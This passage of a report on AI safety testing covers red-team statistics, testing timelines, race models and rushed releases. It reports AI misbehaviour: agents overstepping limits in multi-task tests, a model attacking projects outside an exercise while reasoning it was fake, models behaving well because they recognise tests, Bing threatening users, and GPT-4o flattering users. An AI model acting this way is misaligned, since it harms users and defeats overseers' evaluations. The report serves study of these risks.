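The formula understates the risk when trials resemble one another. In September OpenAI launched "dots", agents powered by Astra that work continuously and handle a user's email. An AI attacker made 2,638 attempts to trick them with malicious messages, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the formula would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.11%. But the attacker worked in 100 chains, repeatedly revising the same email within each. If attempts within a chain tend to fail together, the evidence is closer to that from 100 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 3%. Real attackers may also think of tricks that this one did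 not.

Reading the results also takes time. At five minutes each, 3,000 records take one person 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Developers therefore use models as graders, and people check the cases the graders flag, some of which are false alarms. AISI has released a tool that saves computing time by continuing a test only where the result is still uncertain.

### How new inputs and outputs add to the work

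A model that takes in text, pictures and sound can receive them in seven combinations, counting each alone, the three pairs, and all three together. If it can answer in text or speech, there are 14 routes from input to output. At 3,000 trials per route, testing for one kind of harm would take 42,000 trials. Testers don't have to treat every route equally, but they cannot assume that a safeguard that works on one will work on the others. For example, a photograph and a question may each be harmless but make a dangerous request together.

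Sound also brings faults that written tests cannot find. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o reported that, on rare occasions in testing, the model had imitated the user's voice. OpenAI restricted the model to a few approved voices and added a classifier to stop it if it used any other. To save time, OpenAI converted many of its written tests into synthetic speech, but clear synthetic speech reveals little about how the model handles strong accents or noisy rooms. Red-teaming ran from early March to late June, while the text and image features came out in mid-May. OpenAI held back the new voice mode until later that summer, so releasing one modality at a time gave testers several more weeks with the hardest one.

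For Astra, OpenAI ran tests in which a forbidden request combines text and images, and found that the model generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But testing what models do now adds more to the work than testing these combined requests. Dots use the same model as Astra, which OpenAI had in principle already tested, but each agent now had its own computer and browser, contacted people through email and Slack, and carried on from one task to the next.

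OpenAI therefore had to write new tests. One sent each agent 500 emails, a third of them attacks. Another withdrew permission halfway through a job to see whether the agent would stop. Another gave the agent a series of related tasks with different limits. The agent moderately overstepped its limits in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. A short test would have understated how often dots overstep their limits over longer stretches of work.

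To see how the model behaves as an agent over long periods without waiting that long, OpenAI gave it a simulated clock and a tool for skipping ahead, with time budgets of up to twelve months. OpenAI cautions that the longest setting is very different from the model's training conditions, and that the model may have done less in that setting.

### How long outside testers have had

Developers do not report testing periods in a standard way, and often do not report them at all. The fullest public list is in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, who compiled it with an AI model and checked only parts of it. The table uses that list for every model except Astra, whose figure comes from its system card.

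| Model | Released | Outside testers | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruiting began about 7 months before release |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Recruited experts | About 2.5 months before release (inferred) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
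| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

The first two rows give the length of a whole programme, in which any one expert may have spent only a few hours, while the others give one organisation's time with the model, so the fall from seven months to three days doesn't by itself show that testing has shrunk. METR had about a week for o1-preview and for GPT-4.5, then three weeks for GPT-5 and two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI's time fell sharply between two Claude models released less than three months apart, although CAISI had about a week for both.

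Outside testers seem to have usually had about a week, and sometimes less. That is less than the minimum of 20 working days that both the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, suggest for most serious testing. Among the models for which the table states how long one tester had, only GPT-5 comes close. METR received it four weeks before release, though it spent only three weeks testing.

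Testers say that short testing periods have limited their work. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. In Astra's system card, AISI says that limited time reduced the depth of its analysis and that it could not complete one group of tests on agents. Not every tester examines every model. The list in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, but not Astra.

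None of this measures how long developers spend on their own tests, and they rarely disclose that time. According to press reports, some companies have cut it too.

### What more time cannot fix

Some models recognise that they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned this in 41% of samples at its second-highest effort setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5, and in 51% at its highest. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, and running more trials does not solve that problem. Apollo concluded that, because Astra recognised tests so often and there was so little time to evaluate it, its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

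Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra hard security exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise, and it often reasoned that the setting might be fake. AISI could not yet tell whether Astra attacked only because it believed nothing was real. It warned that other companies' models had caused real incidents after wrongly describing parts of their surroundings as simulated.

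More realistic tests are harder for models to recognize as tests. When OpenAI replayed its employees' past tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it recognized the test in only 9.6% of cases. With those cases excluded, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence than Apollo could gather in three days, but it may still include cases where Astra recognized the test and its written reasoning didn't show it.

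Extra weeks of testing are also of limited use against faults nobody has thought to look for. For example, OpenAI wrote its tests for agents that contact one another or attack the systems around an exercise after its agents had done both in the Hugging Face attack.

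## Why would competition lead developers to cut vetting?

A developer that spends another week on vetting may lose a week to its rivals. How much that matters depends on what the rivals do, so economists and AI researchers have studied the choice with game theory, the mathematics of such decisions. Their models can show when a company that wants to avoid disaster would still gain by taking less care, though not how any particular company behaves.

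### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Vetting is one of the precautions that s covers. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

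Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is large, differences in ability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. If μ is small, the team that skimps most will probably win. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

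Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, it gains something and loses something:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s, and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The gain is ε × s × e/μ.
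- The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The loss is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting as long as the gain is larger than the loss. They stop when s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives:

s = μ/(e × n), or 1 if this comes to more than 1

For example, two bitter rivals (μ = 1 and e = 1) might both start at a safety level of 0.8. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 51%. The gain is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 and the loss is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the team cuts. Its rival does the same, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. Each still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster has risen from 20% to 50%.

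With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster reaches 80%. Each team has only a one in five chance of winning, so its own recklessness is less likely to matter and it has less reason to be careful. Lower enmity leads teams to take more care. At e = 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and no disaster occurs, but with five teams the chance of disaster is still 60%.

### What the teams know about each other

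The danger grows when teams learn how capable they are. Suppose the two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities. The weaker team could drop all its precautions to catch up, so the stronger team can be sure of staying ahead only if its level of safety is no greater than its lead. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the lead is one third on average. The leader's average safety is then also one third, and the chance of disaster is two thirds.

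If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability, because a weak team needs to take more risk than a strong one. The stronger team still wins. The higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 1 averages two thirds, so the winner's safety averages half of that, which is again one third.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to other cases, all with μ = 1.

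| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result with a later model. Teams that see each other's capabilities may discover that they are close and cut corners, or that they are far apart and feel less pressure to do so. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead raises a team's chance of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races, and it makes everyone safer in less decisive ones.

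Today's developers can test a rival's model as soon as it comes out, so they know a good deal about each other, including how close the leading AI models are. Under either model of the race, this is dangerous if a small lead decides who wins.

### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts more of them to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring catastrophe when it does. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

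Suppose, using made-up numbers, that AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it first but has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm $1 trillion. The winner's expected loss is $120 billion (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120). A firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI has an expected loss of $200 billion (0.2 × 1,000). Everyone would be better off if nobody built it, but a firm that expects a rival to go ahead does better by winning. Firms therefore "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda puts it in an account by UChicago Harris (2026).

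Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a bigger catastrophe does not deter firms from deploying AGI and only widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss. If the disaster in the example cost $2 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the winner would lose $320 billion and the bystander $400 billion. Winning would still be better by $80 billion, because the disaster costs a firm the same whether it wins or not. Tan also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings, since the prize for winning would remain.

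The cancellation depends on the disaster being equally likely whether or not a firm joins in. If another racer raised the chance of disaster from 20% to 30%, even a firm that was sure to win would expect to lose $230 billion by joining, compared with $200 billion by staying out. Tan also assumes that the race is already under way and that rivals will accelerate regardless. He contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose whether to start racing. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the cost of misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first.

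These models can explain why a developer would call for a slowdown while continuing to race, which otherwise looks like hypocrisy. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in September 2026, just after his company released GPT-6 Astra, that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A firm in the position that Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues describe could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. It could also want rules for selfish reasons, because rules that bind its rivals would ease the pressure on it.

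### When firms might slow down by themselves

Real firms can watch their rivals and change speed, unlike the teams in Armstrong's model. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. When the more capable firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

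A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, λ, which is the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race from the point where capability and safety are level:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety.
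- If λ is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable, but pacing is.

Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time than pacing. When both firms race, each gains α from its own extra capability and loses β from its rival's, so they prefer both racing to both pacing only if α − β makes up for the danger. But a firm that slows down alone gives up all of α. In the middle range between the limits, both firms would be better off pacing, yet each will race if it expects the other to race. Trust matters most in this range, because a firm that believes its rival will slow down also wants to slow down.

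With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If both firms race, their profits multiply by about 2.7 in each unit of time. If that unit is a year and the hazard is constant, the firms will race whenever the chance of a disaster within the year is below about 39%. Even a risk just under 39% counts as low here because the firms consider only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about other people's losses.

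The leading developer may keep racing even when the hazard is high. If safety has already fallen far behind, the leader would have to give up so much growth while waiting for it to catch up, and would be exposed to danger for so long, that it prefers to keep racing. Early restraint is therefore much more valuable than a promise to slow down later.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new capabilities to themselves for a fixed time before deploying them. The longer this lag, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival notices and responds. At middling hazards, pacing therefore holds only if the lag is short enough. Information about rivals helps in this model because firms can respond to each other's moves, and fear of a response helps restrain both. It does harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams choose only once, so learning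 that a rival is close only gives them a reason to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably closer to reality, since AI companies often use their best models internally before release.

### How much faster does a race go?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect by modeling the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months. They would take 69 months under a common rule that sets the same share of computing power for capability research at every laboratory.

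| | Computing power for capability research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, any delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

To explain the gap, Gan asks how much danger another month's delay must remove before a laboratory accepts it. For a racing laboratory, the answer is:

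N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories, and r is the discount rate, meaning how much less a laboratory values success for each month of delay. π is the share of the industry's final value that the winner receives as a prize, and κ is how strongly arriving early improves the odds of winning it. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, π = 0.5 and κ = 7.5%, the result is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Laboratories under a common rule need only 0.25%, because they count all the danger and no longer gain by beating each other.

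The precise figures deserve little weight, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative. He took the 18-month length of a race and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that racing laboratories would behave accordingly. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it requires laboratories to stop almost all capability research. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 points in the table.

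Gan normally fixes safety research at 5% of computing power. When he raises it to 25% for everyone, racing laboratories respond by increasing capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety effort lowers it to about 4%. More safety research therefore helps, but competitors offset part of the benefit by going faster. Gan expects the same effect under the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but no speed limit.

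Gan also finds that a single cautious laboratory has limited influence. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets about a quarter of the safety benefit of all three slowing down. UChicago Harris's account of Bueno de Mesquita's model is more hopeful, with rivals responding to a believable commitment by slowing down too. Rivals also slow down in Gan's example, but in his model they speed up slightly in response to one laboratory's restraint if the prize is small enough compared with what every laboratory gets anyway.

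### An experiment with people

In the models, developers calculate well, but people may race for other reasons. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Players also got more points immediately for choosing Unsafe. For example, a player whose rival chose Safe got 2.4 points for Unsafe and 1 for Safe. A game lasted nine rounds on average, and players did not know when it would end.

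The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. A winner who had chosen Unsafe might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. They expected people facing a maximum risk of 90% to choose Unsafe less often than people facing 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, to predict their choices, but it did not.

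The rules of the game may partly explain the first failure. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe just once in nine rounds would win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, one unsafe round carried only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player could expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for never choosing Unsafe. Choosing Unsafe once therefore raised a player's expected score considerably in every group.

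When the researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the clearest was imitation. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. People whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker, although the paper's title emphasises it. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, a bigger lead was, if anything, associated with more unsafe choices. In earlier experiments with contests, people did take more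 risks when they had little chance of winning, which supports the general idea.

The experiment cannot show that competition causes unsafe behaviour, because every participant had a rival and no comparison group played alone for the same rewards. The players also risked only their own winnings, had no reputation to protect and faced no regulator. Imitation is still a plausible danger in the real industry, because a company that hears a rival has shortened its tests can use that to justify shortening its own.

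### Does vetting really slow a developer down?

In all these models, a developer has to give up some safety to go faster. This is partly true of vetting, because some tests take days or months however much money a company spends, and engineers who are building safeguards cannot work on the next AI system at the same time.

Vetting delays the release of a finished model more than it delays research. A developer can train its next model while testers examine the current one, and its engineers may already be using the current one internally. A company that cared only about reaching AGI first could therefore vet its public releases quite thoroughly without falling far behind. It would feel more pressure to skip tests before internal use, because any delay there slows research. A company that needs revenue from each model or wants to impress investors also feels pressure to cut vetting before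 public release.

Some safety work also makes a model more useful. For example, training an agent to stay within its instructions makes it safer and also helps sales, because the agent needs less supervision. The trade-off between safety and sales is sharper for measures that customers never notice, such as another month of testing for rare failures, or that they dislike, such as a filter that sometimes blocks harmless questions.

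One company's safety work can help others. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) builds a model in which shared investments in safety become more valuable as more developers take part, so cooperation can be a developer's best choice whatever the others do. This is plausible for methods such as a better way to detect jailbreaks, which a rival can use without making it less useful to the inventor. The argument does not apply to the time each developer must spend testing its own model.

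### Does one winner take the prize?

In Gan's model, a laboratory with a one-year lead over a rival is about 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win the prize. If a lead counted for half as much, three racing laboratories would take more than 29 months instead of 18. Gan also considers ideal open source, where every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once. No laboratory could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late or not at all, and foreign rivals can read what those companies do publish.

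So far, the AI market does not look like a race with one winner. Several companies have led in turn, and customers have moved between them. Tan assumes that whoever comes second gets almost nothing, because the first AGI will bring a decisive strategic advantage. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right to doubt this, coming second is a setback that a company can survive, similar to an enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 in Armstrong's model.

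However, companies act on what they expect, and the past may be a poor guide if AI begins to do most AI research. A lead of a few months could then grow instead of shrinking. A chief executive who thinks this even moderately likely has a reason to hurry that a phone maker lacks. The pursuit of AGI can therefore create more pressure to cut vetting than ordinary rivalry does, but how much more depends on executives' beliefs, which outsiders cannot easily observe.

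Ordinary competition can either speed up or delay the release of AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that an advantage for early entrants can lead firms to deploy AI too soon, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait for a rival to go first so they can learn from what goes wrong, and may even wait too long from the industry's point of view. This is most likely when competitors can learn a lot from a launch and the first company gains little lasting advantage.

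### Who pays when something goes wrong?

Tan's cancellation and Gan's common rule both depend on a disaster that harms every company. Most failures do not harm every company. If a model deletes a customer's files or gives bad medical advice, the customer suffers first, and the developer may lose business or end up in court. Its rivals may gain. In such cases, competition gives the developer a reason to test more carefully.

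Suppose a company would earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model two weeks early, while two more weeks of testing would lower the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 5%. If a fault would cost the company $2 billion in lost customers and damages, the testing would save it $100 million on average, so it would release early. If a fault would cost $5 billion, the testing would save $250 million, and waiting would be the better choice. Reputation and liability protect the public by raising the cost of a fault to the company.

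Commercial incentives to vet work best for faults that people can see and trace to the company. A business that sends 1,000 requests to a model will probably never see a fault that occurs once in 10,000, so it cannot reward the developer for fixing it. Customers who pay for reliability mostly pay for what they notice, such as correct answers and agents that finish their work. Large buyers could demand test results before signing a contract, but they would still need someone they trusted to check the results. A scandal may also damage the whole industry's reputation, in which case the careless company bears only part of the harm.

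Liability is limited in a different way, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A firm worth $1 trillion has no more financial reason to prevent a $50 trillion disaster than a $1 trillion one. Tan argues that liability could deter firms from deploying unsafe AGI if it were large enough. In his two-player model, it would have to reach twice the loss that each player suffers, because without it each player ignores the harm to the other. He concedes that nobody could enforce it after an existential disaster, but thinks the threat would still deter firms because they cannot tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable. The threat could plausibly deter a company that expects to be around to face the claims, but it is less likely to deter one that believes its only alternative is to lose everything to a rival.

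Concern for reputation also restrains developers less near the end of a race. A company that plans to sell a new model every few months has to worry about how a bad release would affect the next one. If its leaders came to believe that one more model would give them a permanent lead, future customers would matter much less to them, and they would have less commercial reason to be careful with their most dangerous models yet.

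## Which releases were rushed, and what followed?

Developers rarely admit that they shortened a test because a rival was close. Most of the evidence comes from leaked emails, former employees, unnamed sources and lawsuits, and it varies widely in strength. An internal email that shows what an executive thought at the time is stronger evidence than a court complaint, which contains what one side hopes to prove.

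### Bing and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by December Google's managers had declared a "code red", according to the New York Times. On 6 February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. A day later Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, built on an early version of GPT-4. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

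Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an email seen by the New York Times that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a new kind of product wins in the long run simply because it started first. Armstrong's model and its successors are based on the assumption that developers believe something like this, and the email is an example of an executive expressing that belief. It doesn't show which tests, if any, Microsoft skipped.

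Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested the new Bing on users in India without approval from a safety board it ran with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied that the tests used OpenAI's technology, then confirmed that some had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

Within days of the launch, Bing's chatbot was threatening some users. In a two-hour conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges and said that very long ones could confuse the model. Testers who mostly held short conversations could easily have missed this behavior. But a user had complained on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022, before the launch, that the chatbot was rude and misbehaving, so the company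 had at least one warning.

In an advertisement, Google's Bard wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after the error, which investors could punish because anyone can check such a mistake.

Google's staff tested Bard and found problems before its release, but disagreed internally about whether they were serious enough to delay the launch. Bloomberg reported in April 2023, using internal messages and interviews with 18 current and former employees, that one employee had called Bard "worse than useless" and asked colleagues not to launch it. Others found that its advice on scuba diving could get people killed. Members of Google's review team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready. Jen Gennai, who led the team, changed the evaluation before it went to senior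 managers, and Bard opened to the public on 21 March. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks, and that the managers had approved only a limited experiment with extra safeguards and warnings.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July the Washington Post reported, based on accounts from three unnamed people, that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. One of the three said that staff "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

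The best support for the story came from a representative of the OpenAI team that ran the tests, who also spoke anonymously. He agreed that the tests had taken one week, and said this was enough time to complete them but the schedule was "squeezed". Afterwards, he said, the team told themselves, "Let's not do it again." A company spokesperson denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful.

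OpenAI had prepared for the short schedule. Its staff rehearsed the tests in the weeks before the launch and had human evaluators waiting in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also agreed in April that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The plan was sensible, but it left little time to study results that were puzzling rather than alarming. The team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

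The week covered only the tests under OpenAI's safety framework, which concern catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. External red-teaming of GPT-4o lasted much longer. In August, OpenAI published its results, rating the model low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomy, and borderline medium risk for persuasion. No known catastrophe has since contradicted those ratings. People later sued OpenAI over other kinds of harm.

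### From months to days

The spokesperson had also promised that OpenAI would allow more time for testing in future. But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight people familiar with the tests told the newspaper that they were given fewer resources as well as less time, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

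Some testers had less than a week to test o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to TechBriefly (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models became more powerful. The Financial Times attributed the hurry to competition from rivals including Google, Meta and xAI.

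Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised safety framework. Automation partly answers the concern, because software can run thousands of tests overnight. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A week of automated tests would find such abilities only if testers already knew to look for them.

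METR publicly supported part of the account in its report on o3, where it described its evaluation as relatively short and limited to simple harnesses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, questioned whether OpenAI had kept its promise to train special versions of its models to see how much a determined misuser could get out of them. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done so only to a limited extent, with an older model. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for such tests and that it was confident in its methods.

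### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts, stoke their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By 27 April the company had realised something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

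OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a frank account of a bad release. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model when users gave an answer a thumbs-up, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

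OpenAI's staff had carried out the usual steps:

- The automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good.
- A small group of users tried the update, and they seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the tests measured flattery. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the pre-launch review. The company went ahead because the metrics were good, despite the testers' unease, and later wrote that "unfortunately, this was the wrong call."

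OpenAI does not mention competition in its account. In November 2025, The New York Times reported that this version had won internal comparisons because people who tried it were more likely to return to ChatGPT. Any consumer business feels pressure to keep its users, and here that pressure affected what OpenAI rewarded the model for more than how long it tested the model.

Running the same tests for another week would probably have produced the same good scores, but a test for flattery could have caught the fault in a day. OpenAI said it would add such a test and would block future launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement.

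### What the lawsuits allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about ending his life. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported their claim that Altman had brought forward GPT-4o's launch to compete with Google, and that the earlier date "made proper safety testing impossible".

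The parents allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI had meant to release GPT-4o later in 2024, and that Altman chose 13 May after learning that Google would present a new Gemini model the next day. They allege that this cut months of planned safety work to one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time to red-team the model.

Much of this comes from the press. The Raines attribute the cut from months to a week to "reports", and several of their quotations about the launch first appeared in the Washington Post. The Post described one compressed week but did not say that OpenAI had originally planned months. The Raines cite no source for the claim that Altman overruled his staff. Later plaintiffs repeated both claims, including Michael Lines in a June 2026 complaint (Tech Justice Law, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint*, 2026), but repeating the claims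 adds no new evidence for them.

Some of the supporting details are weaker than they look. The Raines write that the launch triggered an exodus of safety researchers, beginning with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. But the Post reported that Sutskever had been absent from the company since Altman returned as chief executive the previous November. The Raines also quote William Saunders, a former engineer, describing "rushed and not very solid" safety work. Saunders resigned in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o came out, so he was describing an earlier pattern.

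The Raines' strongest point about testing is that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o on one harmful question at a time. GPT-4o got a perfect score on requests for instructions about self-harm in those tests. In August 2025, when OpenAI published results for GPT-5, it reported that GPT-4o scored 73.5% on newer tests made of longer conversations. OpenAI had made the new tests harder in other ways too, so the length of the conversations may not explain the whole drop. But on the day the Raines sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges, which people in distress often have with chatbots. Bing's chatbot had shown a similar weakness two years earlier.

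OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. It said in a court filing that ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of serious risk for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company has also argued that GPT-4o went through extensive mental-health evaluations before launch, Times of AI reports. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the Raines' lawyer replied that OpenAI had ignored the evidence of a rushed release.

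Even if a court accepts everything the Raines say about May 2024, it will still have to connect that week to events almost a year later, after OpenAI had changed the model several times. The Raines also blame OpenAI's rewritten rules for how ChatGPT should treat conversations about self-harm. The older rules required the chatbot to refuse to engage, but a version published five days before GPT-4o's launch instructed it to give people space to feel heard and not to end the conversation. If the new rules contributed to the death, the fault was partly in what OpenAI intended the model to do, and testers checking whether the model followed the rules would have passed it.

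Judges have so far mostly decided how the cases should proceed. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on mental health, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In April a federal judge allowed another suit, over a man who killed his mother and himself, to continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Neither decision settled whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4o properly. Coordination may help answer that, because the plaintiffs can share the evidence they obtain, which could include OpenAI's test schedules and emails.

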